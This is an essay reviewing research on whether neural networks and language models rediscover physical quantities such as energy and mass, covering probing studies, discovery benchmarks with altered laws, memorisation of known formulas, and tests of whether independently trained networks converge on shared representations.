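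*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated positions and velocities of orbiting bodies. The frequencies in its latent variables were proportional to the orbits' semi-major axes raised to the power −1.4991, very close to the −1.5 in Kepler's third law. But any network whose latent variables repeat once per orbit would give this result, because the orbits in the data already obey the law.

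Finding a quantity inside a network does not show that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, fitted a linear probe for a conserved quantity, then replaced the part of the activations that the probe reads with the corresponding part from a different state. If the network uses the quantity, its next prediction should change accordingly. For a pendulum, the probe recovered energy with an R² of 1.00, but the correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01. For a planet, the R² was 0.80 and the correlation −0.02.

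Liao and Cao point out that these networks mostly received the complete state, which makes energy redundant for predicting the next one. The method also replaces only one copy of the information, and the network may hold others. When they replaced the same part of the activations but measured the effect on an output trained to give an energy-related quantity, the correlation for the pendulum rose to 0.97. They take this as evidence that the training objective decides whether a network uses energy, but an output trained to depend on energy would almost have to use it. A result for waves is more informative. A linear probe recovered energy with an R² of only 0.13 from a network trained to predict the wave's next state, compared with 0.99 from one trained on the conserved quantity itself.

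Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from probes without interventions. The long-memory network plausibly uses its ellipse variables, since they would help it average out errors, but the probes do not establish this. One could test this by changing the encoded orientation of the ellipse and checking whether the predicted orbit turns with it.

A network can encode a system's state perfectly and still have the wrong law of motion. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They gave a control program the exact state but added noise to the rule that predicted the next one. A probe still recovered the state with an R² of 1, but the program got worse at its task. The researchers recommend having a model predict many steps ahead from its latent variables alone, then comparing those predictions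 with the latents it computes from what actually happened. None of the three kinds of model they tested passed this test reliably, although some controlled their systems well.

If the aim is only to have a network represent familiar quantities, it is simpler to train the network to predict them. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) adds force, energy and angular momentum to a planetary transformer's training targets, alongside the next token. Finding energy in such a network with a probe would not be evidence that other learners would arrive at it.

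## Language models that have already read the physics

A transformer trained only on orbits has to get its variables from the orbits, whereas a language model's training text already contains many descriptions of Newton's laws, including the law of gravitation, its variables and the letter G. If a language model receives a table of masses, distances and forces and returns Gm₁m₂/r², it may have inferred the formula from the data, or it may have recognised the column headings and reproduced the formula from its training text.

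A language model's built-in prior comes from its training data instead of its architecture. Greydanus and colleagues could compare their Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one, but the prior in a language model is harder to remove because mass, force and energy appear throughout its training text. A model trained on text about Newton's law of gravitation will probably return that law whether or not an alien would have arrived at it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the result is very weak evidence that the law is observer-independent. Agreement between several language models adds little, since they were trained on much of the same text.

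### Formulas recovered without data

In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found signs that language models remember the Feynman formulas, a common test of symbolic regression. When a small model proposed formulas for these problems, its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would have reduced it gradually.

Their benchmark, LLM-SRBench, changes the formulas in two ways. For 111 problems, they rearranged a Feynman formula to solve for a different variable. Another 128 problems combine standard terms with invented ones, such as a reaction rate of kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. The best program solved 31.5 per cent of the rearranged problems. On the problems with invented terms, the best results ranged from 28.1 per cent in materials science to 9.9 per cent in physics.

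These scores come from GPT-4o-mini and other models that are now old, and rearrangement gave little protection against stronger ones. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, gave several models the descriptions of the rearranged problems without any data. GPT-4.1 got 35 per cent right, more than the best program in the original study had managed with data. One problem asked for the mass of a driven oscillator, given its average stored energy E, amplitude x, driving frequency ω and natural frequency ω₀. The model o4-mini started from the energy formula it knew, averaged it over a cycle and solved for the mass:

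m = 4E / [x²(ω² + ω₀²)].

This is correct physics, but it is no evidence about what a learner would find in measurements, because the model had none.

Renaming the variables does not reliably fix this either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test that gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival explanations, three from the history of science and two invented. The model had to pick the one that reinterpreted existing theory, as Einstein did with Lorentz's theory of the aether. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent with replacements, where guessing would give 50. But it still got relativity right in all 12 trials after the renaming, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever letters are used. *A-SR* (2026) warns that rearranged equations can also keep recognisable algebra.

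### Altered laws of nature

A more thorough remedy is to make the remembered law wrong. For NewtonBench, Zheng and colleagues changed operators or exponents in 12 physical laws to produce 108 altered versions. In one, gravity weakens with distance as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². The model chooses two masses and a distance, receives the force, and repeats this until it is ready to submit a formula. In harder versions, it sees only the output of a larger system, such as the motion of a body, and must infer the force law using other equations that the researchers supply. Without data, every model scored zero, as expected if the altered laws can't be recalled from memory.

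GPT-4.1 did badly even with data. In one run on the altered law of gravity, it doubled the distance and the force fell by a factor of 2.83, which is 2^1.5. An inverse-square law would have given a factor of 4, but GPT-4.1 submitted that law anyway. When it could run Python, it fitted the exponent and found 1.5, so it had apparently fallen back on the familiar law because it could not do the arithmetic.

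Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, ran newer but smaller models on the same benchmark. They also tested each model with EpiCompass, a program that makes the model record its hypotheses and the evidence for and against each one. The table gives the percentage of formulas with the correct form, ignoring the values of constants.

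| Model | Year of test | All tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 65.0 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 72.9 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2026 | 37.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with EpiCompass | 2026 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 2026 | 66.5 | 12.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B with EpiCompass | 2026 | 72.1 | 16.7 |

In the 2026 results, a fairly small model, with some help, nearly matches GPT-5's overall score from 2025. Yu and colleagues did not test the strongest current models, so the results do not measure what those models can do. Models still sometimes hold on to wrong hypotheses. In about a quarter of the failures that Yu and colleagues classified for another small model, it recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*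 (2026) reports the related weakness that models do not consistently choose the best of the laws they have proposed.

To measure how much familiarity helps, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, paired each law with an altered version and kept everything else about the task the same. Some laws were historical, and others came from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' training data ended. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, received four observations of each system and had to give the exact formula. Their average success rates were:

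| Source of the law | Original law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| History of science | 58.6% | 0% |
| Papers from 2026 | 21.3% | 8.9% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that knowing the familiar laws keeps the models from accepting altered ones. That is probably part of the explanation, but four observations are also very few for identifying an unfamiliar formula with several inputs. The 58.6 per cent therefore probably reflects recognition more than inference. Letting the models choose their own experiments did not help much with the altered historical laws, and the best model found only 1.7 per cent of them.

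The models could not have memorised the laws from 2026, yet they found them more than twice as often as the altered versions. A likely reason is that scientists build new laws from familiar kinds of terms, which language models have also learned. A model can therefore learn most of the prior that favours a law from training text that doesn't contain the law.

### Inherited variables

When a model finds the exponent 1.5, it must have used the experiments, because the law it remembers has a different exponent. Success on an altered law therefore shows that the model can infer a law it has not read. But people had already chosen the variables, as they had for BACON. The inputs are called mass1, mass2 and distance, and the output is a force, so even a model that solved every task in NewtonBench would give no evidence that mass is observer-independent.

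*PhysGym*, another interactive benchmark, lets researchers control how much prior knowledge a model receives. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) aims to test the conceptual part of discovery, which it argues earlier benchmarks leave largely untested because they supply the relevant variables. Its simulated worlds still give the model particles with positions. The model places these particles, watches their noisy trajectories and has to work out an unusual law of motion. The best first-attempt pass rate in Yu and colleagues' tests was 15.2 per cent.

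Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, also left out the question. They put 12 models in a simulated room of balls and boxes and told them only to explore. Each of the 14 scenes had one altered law. In one scene, two balls rise whenever they are close together. In another, a force drives a red ball north but pauses after the model pushes or throws something.

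GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose to 28.6 per cent when the researchers told it to look for a law and gave it a clue. The gap between models is smaller than these rates make it look, because a run counted as a discovery only if the law was correct and the model's experiments supported it. Claude Opus 5 also stated the correct law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, but the judge, another language model, never accepted its evidence. GPT-6 Astra's evidence was almost always good enough, and most of its failed runs failed because the law it stated was incomplete.

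This experiment tests the ability to decide what to investigate, which is an important part of discovery. But the models relied on concepts they had read about. One built a pendulum to check whether gravity was tilted, and GPT-6 Astra built a weighing platform to compare two balls, which a learner with no concept of weight would have no obvious reason to do.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) usefully distinguishes finding an explanation among those already available from changing which explanations are possible. Its example of the second is Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that energy is exchanged in fixed amounts, E = hν, which had no place in classical mechanics. Changing an exponent from 2 to 1.5 does not change which explanations are possible.

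### AI-Newton

Another approach is to do without text altogether. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, describe a program that they say derives physical laws "without supervision or prior physical knowledge". It analyses simulated experiments one at a time, searches for formulas that relate the measurements, and names quantities that look useful. It can then use the named quantities in later formulas, which keeps the formulas short. Although AI-Newton had read no physics, its designers gave it a good deal:

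| Supplied | Details |
|---|---|
| Objects | Balls, springs and inclined planes, already separated and labelled by type |
| Measurements | Coordinates of balls, lengths of springs, time |
| Experiments | 46, including collisions, oscillating springs, projectiles and orbits |
| Operations | Arithmetic, powers and derivatives, including derivatives with respect to position |
| Forms of concept | Changing quantities, fixed properties of objects, universal constants, sums over objects |
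| Forms of law | A quantity stays constant, or a quantity equals zero |
| Rules of thumb | Name conserved quantities; if a general law fails in a new experiment, try adding a term |

Within 1,200 trials, the program found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average. The laws included Newton's second law, the law of gravitation and the conservation of energy. Some differed from the textbook versions by a factor of 2, as expected from a search for short formulas.

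The discovery of energy is less impressive because the program's designers supplied much of what it needed. The program found that kinetic energy stays constant in elastic collisions and named that quantity. The law failed for springs, so the program added a term for the energy stored in the spring, and later added terms for gravity. The designers had supplied the idea that laws take the form of constants and the rule for repairing a constant that fails. They had also chosen experiments whose only forces were springs and gravity, so a suitable term always existed.

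Mass is better evidence. The designers allowed for fixed properties of objects but did not specify them. In some runs, the program defined a ball's mass by how far it stretched a spring it hung from, and in others by how fast it oscillated on one. It detected that the two definitions gave the same numbers and kept only one. Removing some of the experiments at random did not stop it from finding the important laws. Mass is therefore robust to the choice of experiments, at least for a learner that already divides the world into objects and looks for their fixed properties.

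### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also use a language model that has not read about a discovery, by training it only on text from before the discovery was made. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) explains why asking a modern model to pretend is not enough. When the researchers told models to write as if they lived in 1914, up to 20 per cent of the outputs contained disclaimers, such as "I am not familiar with that as of 1914". Further training on old texts improved the imitation, but readers could still tell it from real period writing. The remaining option was to train a model from scratch. GPT-1914 was trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914, so it has no later knowledge to suppress, but it is a small model, comparable to GPT-2 from 2019.

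This works only if the texts are dated correctly. A scanned book may have a modern introduction, or a catalogue may give the wrong year. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for later text with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can recall an event from after its cutoff, its training data must include later text. The test can miss leaks, because a model may have been trained on text about an event and still fail to recall it. A correct answer about an earlier event might also come from a modern account. This gap is serious for physics, because a modern preface to a Victorian textbook could reveal that light comes in quanta without mentioning any event on the list.

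According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, Michael Hla trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text to see whether it could derive quantum mechanics. Failure would be weak evidence, because a model this small may reason too poorly to derive it from any text, and success would be convincing only if no later physics had leaked into the training text.

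A comparison with a model of the same size trained on modern text would help to separate poor reasoning from missing knowledge. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text from before 1931, and its developers compared it with a modern twin. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* also describes tests of the model's programming and of how well it predicts later text, but neither requires the model to produce a physical law. Relativity would be a poor target because Einstein published it in 1905 and 1915, so the training text could include 25 years of discussion of it. The neutron would be a fairer target because it was discovered in 1932, after the training text ends.

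An early cutoff also leaves older concepts in the training text. Physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s, so text up to 1900 already contains energy, temperature and entropy. If a model trained on that text derived quantum mechanics, that would show what a learner can build from those concepts, but not that it would have invented them. Testing whether a model would invent energy would require text from before 1840. There is far less of that, and it already includes Leibniz's *vis viva*, or living force, which he defined as mv².

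## Whether independently trained networks learn the same variables

Most of the experiments so far compared a network's variables with those in physics textbooks, which can reveal only variables that physicists have already named. Comparing networks with each other avoids this limitation, since two networks could share a variable that nobody has thought of. It also more directly tests convergence, the claim in the natural abstraction hypothesis that different learners come to use the same summaries.

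### A thousand AI scientists

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained up to 1,000 copies of a network from different random starts and examined whether they had learned the same theory. A Hamiltonian or Lagrangian network learns one function and derives the motion from it by a fixed rule, but this network had to learn the rule as well. For each physical system, a subnetwork calculates a number S from the position x and the velocity v. The program then forms four vectors (x, v and the first derivatives of S with respect to each) and six matrices (three kinds of second derivative of S, and their inverses). Multiplying each vector by zero, one or two matrices gives 4 + 24 + 144 = 172 terms, and the predicted acceleration is a weighted sum of them. The weights are the same for every system, so they act as a general law, while S is specific to each system.

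The researchers introduced the systems one at a time: a spring, a pendulum, a body moving along a line under gravity, a spring that obeys special relativity, and two invented variations on the relativistic spring. They approximated each network's S by c₁ × kinetic energy + c₂ × potential energy, and classified its theory as Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign and Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90 per cent of the networks learned Hamiltonian-like functions. From the third system onwards, the networks shifted towards Lagrangian ones. For a double pendulum, the researchers compared the networks' terms with both textbook rules and found an R² of 0.97 for the Lagrangian and 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. Random pairs of terms usually fitted worse than a constant would.

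Fu and colleagues' main evidence for agreement comes from 50 networks trained on each of the first four systems. They reduced each network's 172 activations to the single combination that varied most, and these combinations were strongly correlated across most of the networks. They conclude that two AI scientists do agree, with some caveats.

The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks, because every network's terms have to add up to the same acceleration. Take a spring whose mass and stiffness are both 1, so its acceleration is −x. One network could learn the energy, S = ½v² + ½x², and use minus the slope of S in the x direction. Another could learn the Lagrangian, S = ½v² − ½x², and use plus that slope. Both terms equal −x, so they would correlate perfectly, although only the first network has learned a conserved quantity. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues report that for the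 simple systems the main combination is mostly the true acceleration.

The same example shows that the spring's motion does not favour energy over the Lagrangian. If over 90 per cent of the networks still learned something like the energy, the cause was presumably something they shared, such as the architecture, the penalties or the method of setting initial weights.

The inputs explain much of the later shift to the Lagrangian. The researchers supplied generalised coordinates, such as angles, and their velocities, which suit a Lagrangian. A Hamiltonian needs momenta, and in a double pendulum each arm's momentum depends on both velocities and on the angle between the arms. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their coordinates "forbid" an accurate Hamiltonian description and that the shift is therefore not very surprising. But the inputs cannot be the whole explanation, because the shift began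 with gravity along a line, where the velocity of a unit mass equals its momentum. The networks also relied on different terms when the researchers trained them on the harder systems first.

Fu and colleagues also report that there appears to be no third description of mechanics besides the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian, at least among their 172 terms. But they chose those terms themselves and built nearly all of them from the derivatives of a single function, which both textbook descriptions also use, so they had little chance of finding a theory of another kind.

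The networks needed fewer terms as the number of systems grew. Perhaps a wider range of tasks leaves fewer theories that work for all of them. But each new system also came with 10,000 more training steps under a penalty on the weights, which could have reduced the number of terms by itself.

### Comparing networks by what they treat as similar

The copies in this experiment had the same 172 terms, so the researchers could compare them directly. Two unrelated networks may have different numbers of latent variables, such as 128 and 512, with no obvious correspondence between them. Researchers therefore often compare which inputs each network represents similarly. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to argue that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality".

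Their measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. Suppose that each of three networks describes four molecules with one latent variable:

| Molecule | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethanol | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Phenol | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Toluene | 7 | 100 | 3 |

In network A, methanol and ethanol are each other's nearest neighbours, phenol's nearest neighbour is ethanol, and toluene's is phenol. Network B has the same nearest neighbours, so A and B score 1, even though their distances are very different. In network C, phenol's nearest neighbour is toluene and toluene's is ethanol, so C matches A on only two of the four molecules and scores 0.5. Real studies typically use 10 or 25 neighbours and measure the fraction that two networks share.

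The score depends on the units of the latents as well as the information in them, so a change of units can lower the score between two networks that have learned the same variables. For example, a spring at rest in the centre can be compared with one state where it is displaced by 0.1 metres and not moving, and another where it is in the centre and moving at 0.05 metres per second. The moving state is nearer to the rest state when velocity is measured in metres per second, but in centimetres per second its distance becomes 5 and the displaced state is nearer.

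Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures a vision model represented as similar. The highest score was only 0.16, and they leave open whether this means strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

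They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world in which each sensor records every event without losing any information. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. With enough data, such a network's measure of similarity becomes, up to a constant,

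log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which tells how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. A lossless sensor only relabels events, so this number is the same for a camera as for a microphone. Real sensors do lose information, and Huh and colleagues accept that two models cannot converge fully if they have access to fundamentally different information.

### Models of matter

The most relevant test for physics is Edamadaka and colleagues' comparison of 59 scientific models. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input. Others take SMILES strings, which represent a molecule's structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO), and some are general language models. The researchers compared the models using a version of the neighbour overlap that gives more weight to pairs that both models place close together.

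Models that read strings and models that received atomic positions gave molecules significantly similar neighbours, with higher similarity scores than the best between language and vision models. General language models given SMILES strings matched the atomic models about as well as specialised string models did. In an earlier version, with 49 models, Edamadaka and colleagues called the agreement between input types modest for molecules and materials. Some agreement was to be expected, because a string determines which atoms are bonded, and the small molecules in this test were close to their lowest-energy shapes.

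Among models that predict the energy of a material, those with smaller errors had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model. The intrinsic dimension of the representations also varied little between models. It was about 5 for a set of small molecules and 8 to 10 for three more varied sets. This is a form of agreement on the number of variables, but models can have the same number of variables without having the same variables, as with the pendulum videos.

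Two other findings count against a universal representation. Training data shaped the representations more than architecture did, as the two MACE models illustrated. When the researchers tested materials models on large molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all performed poorly, yet by some measures their representations became more alike because they had lost much the same information. Similar representations can therefore result from models failing in the same way.

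Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, used a more demanding test. They took four models of comparable accuracy and tried to calculate each one's latents from another's with a linear formula. The average error was 0.66, where 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average. This left roughly 44 per cent of the variation unexplained. When they fitted a separate formula in each small region, which allows for curved relationships, the error was 0.37, leaving about 14 per cent unexplained.

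Chorna and colleagues explain that this is unsurprising, because accurate energy predictions hardly constrain the latents. A model could store the energy in one latent and fill the rest with unrelated facts about the atoms. They also compared two models with the same training structures and almost the same architecture, one trained to predict energies and forces and the other to predict how many electron states are available at each energy. The errors were 0.68 in one direction and 0.56 in the other, about as large as between completely different models, so changing the training goal was enough to change much of what the network represented.

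Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, reached a conclusion more favourable to convergence with seven models. They described each atom's surroundings by their similarity to a fixed set of reference atoms, instead of by a model's own latents, and found that the models then organised these surroundings in consistent ways. The review *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) cites both Chorna and colleagues' finding of distinct representations and Edamadaka and colleagues' finding of convergence. The two findings are compatible, since models can represent the same materials as alike while each also stores a good deal that the others don't.

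### Biases in the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two properties of networks, width and depth, that can raise a similarity score regardless of what the networks learned. With thousands of latents and only about a thousand inputs, even random numbers produce a sizeable score on many measures. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a deeper network has more chances to match well by luck. Larger networks are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if their representations did not converge.

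To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs, so that each picture is paired with a random caption, and repeat the entire calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.07.

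After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a popular measure that uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Edamadaka and colleagues' main measure also kept its trend in this test. For small molecules, however, their evidence of convergence came from a measure based on all pairwise distances and only 1,000 structures, and width may have inflated that result.

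*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement is not only local. For each network, the paper links all the inputs into a tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two networks share. In the example above, networks A and B both link methanol to ethanol, ethanol to phenol, and phenol to toluene, so they share the whole tree. Across vision and language models, this overlap generally increased with model capacity, even after the correction. The scores fell and the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match, so the networks converge more on which inputs are linked than on the distances between them.

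Measured agreement between vision and language models also depends on the size of the comparison set. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the set from 1,024 pictures and captions to 15 million. The overlap among the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. In a small set, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a car of the same make for a language model. Pairs of vision models kept their agreement as the set grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but differ in the details. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*.

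This criticism applies less to the models of matter. Edamadaka and colleagues compared 25 neighbours among 50,000 structures, which is a much finer test than 10 among 1,024. The ranking of model pairs also hardly changed when they used anywhere from 2 to 2,500 neighbours.

Low scores can also understate agreement. A caption leaves out most of a picture and adds the writer's choice of words. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats these differences as noise that lowers the measured similarity. Correcting for it changed the ranking of models and the trends with size.

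No correction of this kind determines what a shared representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection using the disjunction problem from philosophy: if a state responds to both A and B, it is unclear whether it represents A, B, or "A or B". Similarly, temperature and pressure rise and fall together if every gas in the training data has the same density. Two networks trained on that data could have identical neighbours, and we still couldn't tell which of the two quantities they had learned.

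### What independence would require

Agreement between learners that share a bias is weak evidence for observer-independence, so the learners should differ in their data, sensors, architectures and objectives. Most comparisons vary only some of these.

| Comparison | Differences | Things in common |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues' networks | Random start | Data, inputs, list of terms, objective |
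| Chorna and colleagues' pair of models with different goals | Objective | Training structures, nearly all of the architecture |
| Edamadaka and colleagues' materials models | Architecture, some of the data | Atomic positions as inputs, energies and forces as targets |
| Huh and colleagues' vision and language models | Type of input, architecture, objective | Pictures and captions chosen by people |

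A less obvious reason the materials models agree is that nearly all of them learned from energies calculated with PBE, an approximation to quantum mechanics, or a close variant of it. As the models improve, they should converge on the approximation, including its errors, which someone who developed chemistry independently would have no reason to reproduce. Chorna and colleagues found that changing only the approximation used to produce the training data noticeably changed a model's latents.

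Pictures and text differ more from each other than any two sets of calculated energies do, but people produced both. Huh and colleagues also point out that AI developers often aim for human-like systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware. Either practice could cause convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Agreement between learners with different objectives is the hardest requirement to meet, because such learners can store different variables even for a very simple system. For a mass on a spring, a learner that has to predict the greatest force the spring will exert needs only the energy, while one that has to predict when the mass will next stop needs only the point in the cycle. Both variables are physically valid, but neither learner has a reason to store the other's. Convergence is reasonable to expect only among learners with a wide range of tasks,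 and Huh and colleagues limit their argument to these.

Astronomy allows a test with sensors that really differ. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues compared eleven families of models on galaxies observed by several instruments, including the James Webb Space Telescope and a survey that records spectra instead of pictures. They checked whether the models' representations agreed with each other and with physical properties that astronomers already use to describe galaxies. Their results favoured the Aristotelian hypothesis over the strict Platonic one.

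## From rediscovery to observer-independence: arguments and objections

When several networks recover energy from a pendulum, it takes a further argument to conclude that energy belongs to the world and not to the observer. The argument can be written like this:

1. Different learners recovered the same variable from the same system.
2. The learners had nothing else in common that would have led them to this variable.
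3. If so, something about the system led them to it, and would lead any other learner to it too.
4. A variable to which a system leads every learner is a feature of the world.
5. Therefore, the variable is a feature of the world.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that the variable is observer-independent. Premise 4 is a philosophical claim, and experiments alone could not establish it.

### What counts as the same variable

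Two learners can agree on the number of variables, on the information in them, or on the coordinates, and their agreement is evidence of observer-independence only for what they agree on. If their latent variables are only reparametrisations of each other, the agreement shows at most that the information in those variables is a feature of the world.

Even "the same information" needs a limit on how hard it is to translate one description into the other. The present state of a frictionless double pendulum and its state an hour ago determine each other exactly, so each is a reparametrisation of the other. But large swings are chaotic, so nobody could compute one from the other in practice. A learner that stored the earlier state would share a physicist's information only in the sense that an encrypted letter contains the same information as the original. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't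 limit how hard the translation can be, so premise 1 should require one that is easy to compute.

A single system may also not be enough to identify a variable. Vervoort, Shevlin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Learning Applied to Scientific Discovery* that SciNet and a similar program could handle particular laws but not theories. SciNet found the stiffness and damping of a spring, but not the equation that contains them or Newton's second law, which covers both springs and planets. AI-Newton has since gone further by extending one energy formula from collisions to springs. The distinction is still useful, because a network that finds a constant for the spring has found energy only if the same quantity also accounts for what happens when a moving ball hits the spring.

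### Which systems researchers test

Researchers mostly test their programs on springs, pendulums and planets, because they know the answers. Physics courses feature these systems because a few simple variables describe them. Success on these systems is therefore poor evidence that a few variables can summarize most physical systems well.

Unpublished failures make the problem worse. Suppose a method works on 30 of 100 systems, and researchers publish every success but only one failure in ten. Readers will see 30 successes and 7 failures, a success rate of 81 per cent.

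The best reply is that textbook systems are a reasonable test of convergence, even though they are a biased sample of the world. If learners disagreed about a pendulum, we would have little reason to expect them to agree about a flame. Some researchers have also published failures, such as Boyuan Chen's unmatched variables and Bukowski and colleagues' runs without labels.

In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt describe a case in which the choice of test made a method look much better than it was. Two groups used autoencoders to detect unusual particle jets, assuming that a network trained on ordinary jets would reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. Top-quark jets served as the unusual jets, and the method detected them. In one study it worked even when up to 10 per cent of the training images were top-quark jets. But when another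 group trained the network on top-quark jets and used it to look for ordinary ones, it did worse than picking jets at random. Top-quark jets have more structure than ordinary jets, so the original method probably worked only because simpler images are easier to reconstruct.

A similar swap would be a good check on rediscoveries. A program that seems to find conserved quantities may instead be finding simple functions that change slowly. Researchers could test this on a system where the conserved quantity has a complicated formula and some simple quantity drifts slowly.

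### What the learners have in common

*Abstractions are not Natural* rejects premise 2. It argues that when two systems converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the systems are similar. They would need to share senses, surroundings, constraints such as limited memory, and goals, according to the essay.

The essay illustrates the effect of goals with a hypothetical game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably divide the grid into top and bottom, and the second into rim and middle.

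The game shows how goals can create abstractions, but it is a weak test of Wentworth's hypothesis. Each round starts from a random pattern, so no pixel carries information about any other, and the grid has no macrovariable for the players to share. A fairer test would give two learners different goals in a world that has a macrovariable, such as a box of gas.

In a comment on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth replies that learners need to share little more than their surroundings to converge on the same abstractions. Different senses make this harder, but capable learners can overcome the difficulty, as humans did when they found uses for infrared and radio waves. He accepts that the hypothesis would be falsified if learners with different goals and constraints failed to converge, provided that their tasks reward fairly general abilities and they have acquired those abilities.

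This reply makes the hypothesis testable, but defenders could use the proviso to explain away almost any failure. If a learner has no variable for energy, they can always say it wasn't general enough. To prevent this, researchers would have to define general ability before the experiment, without mentioning energy.

In practice, the learners in most experiments also share sensors, data and targets that people chose. Combining all existing datasets would not remove this human influence, because people made all of them. A partial answer is that physicists can use a theory to build a thermometer, but the theory does not determine the thermometer's readings. The data therefore do not merely reflect human theory, although other sensors might still have revealed other variables.

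Another limitation of simulations is that programmers write them using the familiar variables, so a simulation can't show that real fluids or flames have such variables. Simulations can still test whether learners converge, since learners can agree or disagree about a simulated world as well as about a real one.

### From the tested learners to all learners

Wentworth expects untested learners to agree mostly because of the system they are predicting. If chaos and noise leave only a few quantities useful for distant predictions, every learner that makes such predictions has to rely on those quantities, whatever its internal workings.

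Another reason is that all physical learners have limited memory, so they benefit from compression. A few numbers, such as position and velocity, can stand in for the roughly 10²⁵ that describe an apple's atoms. The laws of physics are also the same everywhere, so no learner needs a separate set for each place.

The *convergent abstraction hypothesis* is the weaker claim that, given these pressures, learners with similar architectures may agree, but may stop agreeing when the architecture, the objective or the scale changes. The analogy is with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move efficiently through water. But their shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, have quite different bodies.

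Image classifiers provide some evidence for this. They usually agree with people about ordinary photographs, but Boge and de Regt cite a case in which a little carefully chosen noise made a network classify a panda as a gibbon, with more confidence than it had originally classified it as a panda. The network had evidently relied on different features from people, which happened to give the same answers on ordinary pictures. This difference is partly due to architecture. Classifiers that have to give the same answer at several resolutions are harder to fool, and the changes that still fool them often make sense to people, such as adding spikes to an elephant and colouring it green so that it is classified as a dinosaur.

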